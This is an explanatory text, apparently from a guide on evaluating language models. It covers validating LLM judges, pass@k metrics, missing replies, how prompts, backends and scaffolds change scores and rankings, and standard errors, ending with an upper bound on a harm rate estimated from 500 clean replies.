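Earlier studies found that judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in 21 judges, with correlations between length and verdict all below 0.011, but they used only one set of judging instructions. Lushtaku and colleagues note that judges also tend to favour their own writing. This is a reason to override Inspect's default, which lets a model grade itself.

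A judge that performs well on one set of replies may perform poorly on another. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels are based on correctness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes three changes that can make a judge less reliable in safety tests: a new attack that distorts the replies, a new model with a different style, and a new category of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

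#### Validating a judge

To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should label the same replies, because their agreement with each other shows how closely the judge can be expected to agree with them. The researchers use part of the sample to choose the judge and its prompt, and the rest to measure how often the judge agrees with the people. Using the same replies for both would tend to overstate agreement, because the chosen judge might just happen to suit those replies.

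*BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning in language models, follows most of this procedure. Its researchers tried out definitions on 12 examples, compared judges on 21 labelled ones and tested their choice on 86 others. They dropped two labels on which the judge's kappa stayed below 0.3. Dropping them made the remaining results more reliable but left the study with no results for those two behaviours.

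*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that studies used a median of two human evaluators, and identified the lack of bias testing as the largest gap.

A harm test also needs a separate count of the harmful replies that the judge misses. A random sample of 50 replies from a model that nearly always refuses may contain no harmful ones, so perfect agreement between the judge and human labels would show little about whether the judge catches them. The company in the running example could give its judge 50 replies that people have labelled harmful, including subtle ones and partial answers. Suppose the judge catches only half of such replies, and the model gives two harmful replies during the test. If the judge's errors are independent, it would miss both a quarter of the time, and the harness would then print 0.000.

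The validation applies only to the judge the researchers tested. The judge consists of the model, prompt, output format and settings such as temperature, and changing any of them can change the verdicts. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several popular tests have used as a judge. Researchers who stored the replies can score them again with another judge, but they would have to validate that one too.

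### Combining several attempts

Models often give different replies to the same prompt, so evaluators may run each item several times and then combine the results. The mean is the share of attempts that succeed. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

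pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

Evaluators don't know *p*. Usually they run *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the successes *c*. They can then estimate both measures from all the possible groups of *k* attempts:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is 0 when *b* is larger than *a*.

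Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 attempts, and *k* is 3. Of the C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three attempts, 4 contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. The mean is 0.600, pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 = 0.967, and pass^3 is 20/120 = 0.167.

A programmer who can test three proposed solutions and keep the best may care about pass@3, but a company that wants an agent to handle refunds unsupervised should care more about pass^3 or a stricter measure.

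For a test with many items, evaluators compute the measure for each item and then average the results. Using the overall mean as *p* would give a different answer. For example, if a model always solves one of two items and never solves the other, its average pass@3 is 0.5, but putting its mean success rate of 0.5 into the formula would give 0.875.

On a harm test, "success" means the model helped with a harmful request. Someone who wants that help can keep asking and needs only one useful reply, so pass@*k* is the more relevant measure. If a model helps 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. The company in the running example sent each request once. With one attempt per request, all three measures are equal, and the data can't show what happens when someone asks again.

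### Missing attempts

The reporting rule also has to cover attempts that produced no score. If two of the agent's four failures in the last example were network errors, an evaluator might leave them out, which would give the agent 6 successes in 8 attempts. Its mean would rise from 0.600 to 0.750 and its pass^3 from 0.167 to 0.357.

None of the 50 repositories that Masters and colleagues examined reported the number of failed, errored or skipped attempts next to the headline score. The researchers sorted them into three groups:

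- Eleven had a rule that could visibly change the headline score, for example by turning a failure into an ordinary zero.
- Thirty-one lost failures in ways that a reader couldn't see from the published results.
- Nine recorded failures somewhere, but not next to the score.

The numbers add up to 51 because simple-evals appears in two groups.

When FastChat, the software behind MT-Bench, can't find a score in the judge model's reply, it records −1 and leaves that item out of the average. This could raise a model's average if its worst answers are the ones that go unscored. Promptfoo, another testing tool, gives an unreadable verdict a score of 0, the same as a real failure.

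Inspect is in the third group and nearly solves the problem, because an error fails the whole run by default. But if a user turns off that default, the average covers only the remaining items, without a count of each kind of failure.

The researchers chose popular repositories that compute scores for papers and leaderboards, so their result is not an estimate for all evaluation software. It also concerns what the code does when something fails, which may happen rarely. To see how much reporting rules matter in practice, they took published outputs and scored them again:

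| Test | Rules compared | Largest effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Different code for running the tests | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Different ways of extracting the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Missing patches as failures, or left out | 2.3 |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | Fixed rules or an LLM judge | 4.2 |
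| τ-bench (customer service) | Final database or tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Above the median, or gold medal only | 20.9 |

The small effects on HumanEval and GPQA are reassuring, since independently written scorers mostly agree when the task is simple. The largest number comes from comparing two different measures on MLE-Bench, where 34.2% of submissions beat the median human competitor and 13.3% would have won gold. There is no reason to expect these rates to match, but calling both a "pass rate" would hide the difference. The τ-bench result is more worrying because both scorers are supposed to measure whether the agent completed the task.

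In the SWE-bench comparison, two agent scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, used the same version of GPT-4o on 500 bugs. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of them, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if a missing patch counts as a failure, and by 13.3 if only submitted patches count. These gaps are consistent with SWE-agent solving 116 bugs and Agentless solving 194, which is 23.2% and 38.8% of all the bugs, or 25.8% and 39.1% of the submitted patches.

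Which rule is fairer depends on why the patches are missing. An agent that gives up or runs out of budget has failed to fix the bug, but one whose container crashed may not have had a proper chance to fix it.

### Twenty empty replies

Suppose 20 of the company's 500 calls returned nothing, and the scorer counted all 20 as harmless. The harness would still print 0.000. An empty reply doesn't always cause an error, so the log could still show "success" and 500 scored items. The token total wouldn't reveal the problem either, because 14,000 tokens could be 500 replies averaging 28 tokens or 480 averaging about 29. Someone would have to check the item records to find the empty replies.

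The company can then make its claim only about the 480 requests that the model answered. If the model would have helped with all 20 of the others, the harm rate across all 500 would be 4%.

If the network dropped the 20 calls at random, the other 480 replies are a good guide to the missing ones. But if a content filter removed them, the missing replies may include the most harmful things the model wrote. Masters and colleagues found that lighteval, a harness from Hugging Face, can store an empty reply when the filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocks the output, and then score it 0. On a harm test scored like the one here, that 0 would mean a harmless reply. The company could defend that score if it sells the model only behind the same filter, but not if it plans to publish the weights.

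Empty replies have affected published results. Batzner and colleagues compared official HELM records with their own reruns of the same tests. On one reasoning test, the official records for Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI, contained empty replies with scores of zero. In the reruns, the models replied and scored low but above zero. Because these models are weak, the zeros could easily have been mistaken for real results.

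The company can rerun its 20 requests in a few minutes. If the replies are empty again, it should report 0 harmful replies, 480 harmless ones and 20 missing.

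## How test settings change scores and rankings

The same replies can get different scores depending on the scoring rule, but evaluators also make choices that change the replies. They word the prompt, decide how many solved examples to include, set how randomly the model picks its next token, and choose the software that runs the model. For an agent, they also choose the scaffold. Some of these choices seem too minor to report, but they can change which of two models looks safer.

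### One character between examples

Many test prompts begin with a few solved examples, so that the model can see what form of answer the evaluator expects. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters for separating these examples and kept the rest of the prompt the same. These are the best and worst MMLU scores for each model, in per cent:

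| Model | Best score (separator) | Worst score (separator) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) |

By changing the separator for every model at once, the researchers could put any of the smaller models in first place.

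The table compares the extremes of 30 options, so it overstates the typical effect. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Few evaluators would choose a question mark to separate examples. The effect also depends on the test. On the harder set of ARC questions, the gaps for the four open models were only 1.8 to 10.5 points.

Adding a line to the prompt that names the separator partly fixes this problem. The line raised Qwen's average MMLU score across the 30 characters from 49.7% to 63.9%, which suggests that Qwen had often failed to detect where the examples ended. It raised the smaller Llama's average by only about 3 points.

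### Reversing a safety ranking

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied several settings together while testing three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five safety-related benchmarks. These were TruthfulQA (common false beliefs), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process. Each benchmark had about 295 items.

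The researchers combined these settings:

- **Prompt template:** a minimal instruction, one that gives the model a role, a detailed one, or one that asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- **Sampling:** always the most probable token (known as greedy decoding), or random sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7, averaged over five repeats.
- **Solved examples:** none, three or five.
- **Scoring:** a label extracted from written text, or the most probable of the fixed answers. The second method ran only with greedy decoding.

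Written answers allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations per benchmark, and fixed answers allow another 4 × 3 = 12. Four benchmarks have all 48 combinations. CrowS-Pairs works only with fixed answers, so it has 12. The total is 204 combinations, which gives 612 results, or "cells", across three models.

For two models A and B, let *N*₊ be the number of combinations in which A scores higher, *N*₋ the number in which B does, and |*C*| the number of all combinations, including ties. Then

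rank-flip rate = min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / |*C*|

Suppose model A beats model B in 7 of 12 combinations of test settings, loses in 4 and ties in 1. A third of the combinations (4/12 = 0.333) would then support the opposite of the usual verdict. This rate is 0 if one model never beats the other, and it can't exceed 0.5.

The table shows the highest rate among the three pairs of models, and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared:

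| Benchmark | Combinations | Highest rank-flip rate | Rankings that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.479 | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | 48 | 0.438 | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 0.354 | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | 48 | 0.292 | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 0.250 | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could publish any of the six possible rankings of the three models and truthfully report the settings that produced it. One of those rankings appeared only at a temperature of 0.7.

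Mixing two scoring methods explains only part of the instability. On TruthfulQA, the models ranked in the same order in all 12 combinations that used fixed answers, while the highest rate among the written answers was 0.361. On XSTest, the written answers alone produced all six rankings.

The rank-flip rate does not reflect the size of a difference. A lead of one item counts as much as a lead of 20 percentage points, so a high rate may mean only that two models are nearly tied. A near-tie is still a reason to doubt the claim that "A is safer than B", but it is less alarming than two large leads in opposite directions.

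All 612 cells used quantised models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits (here 4) to save memory. Li and colleagues repeated 54 cells at 16 bits to check whether this affected the results. The median score changed by 1.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. But Yi's score on XSTest changed by 20.7 points, so a company that tests a 16-bit model and releases a 4-bit version can't assume that the released version would get the same score.

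In a separate experiment, the researchers ran the 16-bit Qwen model through lm-eval, HELM and Inspect with nominally the same settings: greedy decoding, no solved examples and 300 items. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. But Inspect compared the probabilities of answer letters, lm-eval compared the probabilities of whole answers, and HELM ranked each answer joined to its question. Each package also drew its own 300 items. The gaps therefore combine the effects of several differences, as with LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores.

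*SafetyRepro* shows that rankings can reverse under settings that evaluators use. It can't show how often published rankings would reverse, because the researchers chose the settings by hand and tested only three small models, with one set of items per benchmark. They also didn't test attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help, which matter more to the company with 500 harmful requests than any of these five tests.

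### Serving software and providers

An inference backend is the program that loads a model's weights and generates its tokens. Different backends may produce different replies even with greedy decoding, which doesn't choose tokens at random.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, tested this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, five backends and six benchmarks. They used 16-bit weights and the same graphics card throughout. The table gives the average difference from Hugging Face's Transformers library under greedy decoding, in percentage points:

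| Model | Hugging Face pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The researchers attribute LangChain's differences to the way it formats prompts. Ollama uses both a converted copy of the weights and its own prompt formatting, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They attribute vLLM's result with Qwen to differences in arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which may change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen.

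However, the study's list of default settings suggests another explanation for Qwen. For Qwen, Transformers applies a "repetition penalty" by default, which makes tokens that have already appeared less probable, and vLLM does not. The researchers don't list this penalty among the settings they fixed for the greedy runs. Neither program penalises repetition by default for Llama or Gemma, and with those models vLLM matched Transformers almost exactly. When the researchers instead gave every backend the same penalty and turned on random sampling, Qwen's average difference on factual tests fell from 1.7 to 0.7 points, although sampling should have added variation. If the penalty is the cause, evaluators can remove the difference by changing one setting.

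Masoudian and colleagues also estimate that backends themselves account for about 39% of the variance users see when they leave every program at its defaults. They divide the variance under greedy decoding (0.00074) by the variance under defaults (0.00190). The estimate would be too high if an unmatched penalty caused some of the greedy variance.

Default settings can matter more than the backend. By default, vLLM stops a reply after 16 tokens and Transformers after 20, while Ollama has no limit. The replies in the running example average 28 tokens. A 16-token limit would cut most of them short and could end a harmful reply before any harmful detail appeared.

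Here too, averages can hide changes in individual answers. In at least one comparison, 40% of Llama's TruthfulQA answers switched between right and wrong.

Small models may be unusually sensitive to the choice of backend, and these results come from a single graphics card. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five backends against Transformers on models of 4 to 30 billion parameters and also concluded that the backend affects scores.

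The research group Epoch AI found that one model scored between 74% and 80% on the science test GPQA Diamond, depending on the configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* covers differences in the test itself and in how the model is accessed. The default temperature was 0 in EleutherAI's harness, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and 1.0 in OpenAI's code for its gpt-oss models. When people use a model over the internet, the provider usually chooses the backend, and the choice of provider caused the widest swings in scores.

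Readers can rarely check for such effects. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the entries in their database of published results don't identify the platform that ran the model.

### Splitting an agent's score

To separate a scaffold's influence on an agent's score from the model's, evaluators can run every model in every scaffold. Here are invented success rates for two of each:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
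|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 62 | 56 |
| Model B | 56 | 60 | 58 |
| Average | 53 | 61 | 57 |

The variance of the four scores is 21, and it splits into three parts:

total variance = model + scaffold + interaction = 1 + 16 + 4

The models' averages each lie 1 point from the overall average of 57, so the model variance is 1² = 1. The scaffolds' averages each lie 4 points from it, so the scaffold variance is 4² = 16. If the two effects added up, model A in scaffold 1 would score 57 − 1 − 4 = 52, but it scores 50. Each of the four scores differs from its predicted value by 2 points, so the interaction variance is 2² = 4. The interaction measures how much better or worse a scaffold suits one model than another. Here it is large enough to reverse the ranking, since B scores higher in scaffold 1 and A scores higher in scaffold 2.

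Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold, which they call the "harness", often affects scores more than the model does. They limit the claim to long tasks and models of similar ability.

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point gap across the six leading models in SEAL. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

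Much of this evidence comes from public leaderboards and companies with a commercial interest in the results. The SWE-bench Pro figures come from Morph, which develops WarpGrep, a search tool that Zhang and colleagues also cite for improving scores. Another example compares Grok 4's score in an independent scaffold (58.6%) with its score in its developer's own scaffold (72–75%). Such comparisons often involve different teams, budgets and numbers of attempts. Comparing 9.5 points with 4.9 also slightly understates how much the choice of model matters, because selecting the top six models on a leaderboard narrows the range of their scores.

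### A closer look at the experiment

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

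The variance across scaffolds for each model averaged 18.48, and the variance across models within each scaffold averaged 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out that both averages include the interaction between scaffold and model. Applying the three-way split to the table instead attributes about 88% of the variation to the scaffold, 3% to the model and nearly 10% to the interaction.

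The study's design made this result likely, so it supports the thesis less strongly than it appears to. The researchers chose models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of each other, which kept the model's share small. They built the scaffolds themselves, ranging from bare to elaborate. The minimal one didn't retry failed tool calls or check the agent's work, and it could submit an empty patch. A different choice of models and scaffolds could have produced almost any split.

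They also report six reversals, in which one model beats another in one scaffold but loses to it in a different one. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts. In the first run alone, the models tied in those three comparisons, leaving only three reversals.

The two runs of each combination are surprisingly close, differing by at most one task out of 100. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that simply rerunning an agent changed the outcome of about 13% of hard tasks. At that rate, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by about three successes, and agreement within one task in all nine combinations would be very unlikely. The two runs may therefore make the results look more stable than they are.

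The use of SWE-bench Verified is another weakness of this experiment. OpenAI had already stopped using the test because it found it "increasingly contaminated" (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

### Evidence from other comparisons

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. A simple split attributed 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data couldn't separate the two effects for most models. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate them, the model accounted for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

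These results are almost the reverse of the small experiment's, but both can be accurate for their own data. Bulut's runs span almost three years of progress, so the models differ greatly. His estimate for the scaffold is also imprecise, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Still, scaffolds varied less than models on both benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues wrote that their thesis would be in tension with this kind of analysis if that happened consistently.

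Liu and Han provide a better test of whether scaffolds matter in practice, because they compared each change of scaffold with a rerun on the same scaffold. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. Changing the scaffold changed the outcome of about 13% of hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the agent did. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Across four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

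They did find large effects for particular pairings of model and scaffold. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't continue replies that reached their length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Someone who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

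Scaffolds can also greatly affect scores when context is limited. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited agents to 20,480 tokens of context and compared two versions of one scaffold. Agents solved 72 of 169 tasks with the version that shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck, and 43 with the version that kept the full conversation. This is good evidence that a scaffold can limit what a model achieves, although many agents now work with far more context.

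Across these studies, good scaffolds for programming often perform about equally well, but a poor scaffold, or one that suits a model badly, can lower that model's score by 10 points or more. These results don't support a general rule that the scaffold matters more than the model, but they are a reason to repeat a test in another scaffold before attributing an unusually low score to the model.

### One fixed scaffold or a grid

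Evaluators can respond by running every model in the same scaffold. The results then show which model does best in that scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that if the scaffold raises every model's score by the same amount, the increase cancels out when evaluators compare models. An interaction, where the scaffold helps some models more than others, does not cancel out. In the invented example, evaluators would rank B first if they used scaffold 1 and A first if they used scaffold 2.

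An evaluator that uses the same scaffold for every model may also change that scaffold over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its page on *SWE-bench Verified*, so a newer model could score higher than an older one partly because of the upgrade.

Testing every model in every scaffold makes it possible to measure how much the model, the scaffold and their pairing each contribute, and to check whether the ranking holds when the scaffold changes. Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least two models and two scaffolds, with the same tasks, time limits and scoring. Liu and Han's results show why these tests should also be repeated, since otherwise ordinary variation can look like an effect of the scaffold.

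Zhang and colleagues report that their grid cost about $216, but more precise results cost more. After *Harness or Model?* (2026) cut its repeats from three to two, its planned design could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of that size only about half the time, and that detecting a 5-point difference four times in five would take 445 tasks.

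A company that tests its product on 500 harmful requests to find out how often it gives harmful help needs the rate itself, which a ranking doesn't include. If the company sells a chatbot with fixed instructions and settings, it should test exactly that configuration. If it plans to publish the weights, users will be able to choose their own prompts, backends and scaffolds, so it needs to test a grid of combinations. Suppose it runs the 500 requests on 12 combinations and gets 15 harmful replies from one and none from the other 11. The average harm rate is 0.25%, but anyone who wants harmful help can use the combination with a rate of 3%.

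## How much uncertainty a score carries

A model that scores 80% on 500 questions would probably score a little higher or lower on 500 others of the same kind, even with the same settings. The standard error that harnesses print next to a score estimates this variation. It doesn't include the effects of changing the prompt, backend or scaffold, which can be much larger.

### Deriving the standard error

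In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, who works at Anthropic, explains how to apply the ordinary statistics of experiments to language model tests. The paper treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible items, so the score is an estimate of the model's average over that population.

Let *p* be the probability that the model gets a randomly chosen item right. With probability *p* the score is 1, which is 1 − *p* above the average. Otherwise it is 0, which is *p* below the average. The variance is the average squared distance from the average:

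*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The standard error (SE) is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, about 3.5 points, from 76.5% to 83.5%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average. Halving the width would take 2,000 items, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

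### Related items

The derivation requires independent items, but many tests contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. MGSM contains the same 250 math problems in ten languages.

A clustered standard error adds a term for this:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

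Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different items in the same group, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models, in percentage points:

| Test | Items | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
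|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

In the extreme case, every item in a group has the same score. A test of 500 items made from 50 questions in ten wordings each would then contain only 50 independent observations, and the standard error of an 80% score would be 5.7 percentage points instead of 1.8.

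According to Inspect's *Scoring Metrics*, the harness can compute clustered standard errors, but the user has to name the field that identifies the groups. Otherwise it treats all items as independent.

### Repeated attempts

A single score varies for two reasons. Some items are harder than others, and a model may answer the same item differently each time. If *V*(items) is the variance between items, *V*(replies) is the average variance within an item, and the model attempts each item *K* times, then

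SE² = (*V*(items) + *V*(replies)/*K*)/*n*

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *V*(items) is 1/12 and *V*(replies) is 1/6. With 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 points with one attempt per item and 1.5 points with five. It would still be 1.3 points with unlimited attempts, because repeating the same items doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which items were chosen.

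An evaluator who treated the five attempts on each item as separate observations, 2,500 in all, would report a standard error of 1.0, but no number of repeats on these items could bring the actual standard error that low. By default, Inspect avoids this by averaging the attempts on each item before computing the standard error, though a user can turn the averaging off.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to reduce the variation between replies. If the model then always gives its more probable answer to a true-or-false question, an item with a 60% chance of success becomes a certain success, and one with a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. In the example with evenly spread chances, this triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as for one attempt per item at the normal temperature, and repeated attempts at each item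 can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change, rising from 67% to 75% if the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 items right and model B gets 380, a difference of 4 points. If all an evaluator has is the two averages and their standard errors, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = √(1.79² + 1.91²) = 2.6 points

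The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.1 to 9.1 points, so the result is consistent with no difference.

Because models A and B answered the same questions, an evaluator with the item records can compare them question by question. Suppose both were right on 347 items, both were wrong on 67, only A was right on 53, and only B was right on 33. A then leads by 4 points on average. The difference is 0 on each of the 414 items where the models agree, and pairing reduces the standard error of the average difference to 1.8 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 7.6. This comparison requires no extra model runs, but it is impossible if the harness saved only averages.

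Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how such calculations can change a conclusion. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on a programming test and 2.7 on MGSM. Galleon's lead is statistically significant. Dreadnought's two leads are not, because the programming test has only 164 items and MGSM's 2,500 items are the same 250 problems in different languages.

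Evaluators can use the same methods to calculate in advance how many items they need. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time would take 969 items, and recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. But Miller mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models. The calculation's assumptions imply 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727. Both figures apply only if the evaluator can score each item by the exact probability of a right answer. If each model writes one reply per item and the scorer marks it right or wrong, Miller's formula gives about 3,600.

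Small subsets of a test are therefore a poor way to separate similar models. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared rankings from small selections of items with rankings from the full tests. With 25 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 51% of the comparisons among models with 8 billion parameters were unlikely to match the full test. Ranking similar models consistently often took as many as 250 items, and with that many, random selection did about as well as specialised selection methods.

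Leaderboards add the problem of multiple comparisons. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, each with a 5% risk of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each difference. In *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for these calculations, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public comparison were not significant after such a correction.

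### These items or others like them

Miller assumes that the reader cares about a wider population of items, but sometimes the reader only wants to know how the model performs on the test itself. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the average on a fixed set of items "benchmark accuracy" and the average over all potential items like them "generalized accuracy". Their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

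The best estimate of a model's benchmark accuracy and of its generalised accuracy may both be 80%, but the generalised figure is more uncertain. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's replies vary, so the ordinary standard error is too large for it. Generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. One model can therefore be reliably better than another on a particular test even when the evidence doesn't show which is better on similar questions.

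Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models. A simple version of such a model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the item

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer and the difficulties follow a bell curve. The replies from all the language models help to estimate how hard each item is. On GPQA Diamond, according to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, the different methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy. The ordinary standard error gave the widest intervals, averaging several attempts per item gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

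The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as how the difficulties are distributed. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and the results can also reveal problems with a test. The difficulty labels that GPQA's question writers assigned were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

A mixed model also separates the variation between items from the variation between repeated attempts at the same item. Some of the language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about tables of data and one about logical validity. Their results on the table questions varied less across repeated attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. Adding questions would therefore improve the table estimate most, while repeated attempts would help more with the logic problems.

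This method can't do much for a company with one model and 500 scores of 0, because the scores contain no variation to analyse.

### No harmful replies in 500

With a standard error of 0, the usual interval for the company's harm rate runs from 0 to 0. Adjusting for clustering doesn't change this, because every score equals the average.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual confidence interval is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests in which they knew the model's true success rate, then counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 items, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

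Those simulations covered success rates from 0 to 1. For rare events, the problem persists even with 500 items. If a model gives harmful help with 1 request in 1,000, it has a 61% chance of giving none in a 500-request test. In those cases the harness would print an interval of 0 to 0, so its nominal 95% interval would miss the true rate most of the time.

A better method is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. With a harm rate of *p* and independent trials, the probability of no harmful replies is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit:

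(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.0060

If none of 500 replies is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is about 0.6%, or about 6,000 per million comparable requests. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of replies. The true rate could be far lower, including zero, but these 500 replies alone aren't enough to show that.

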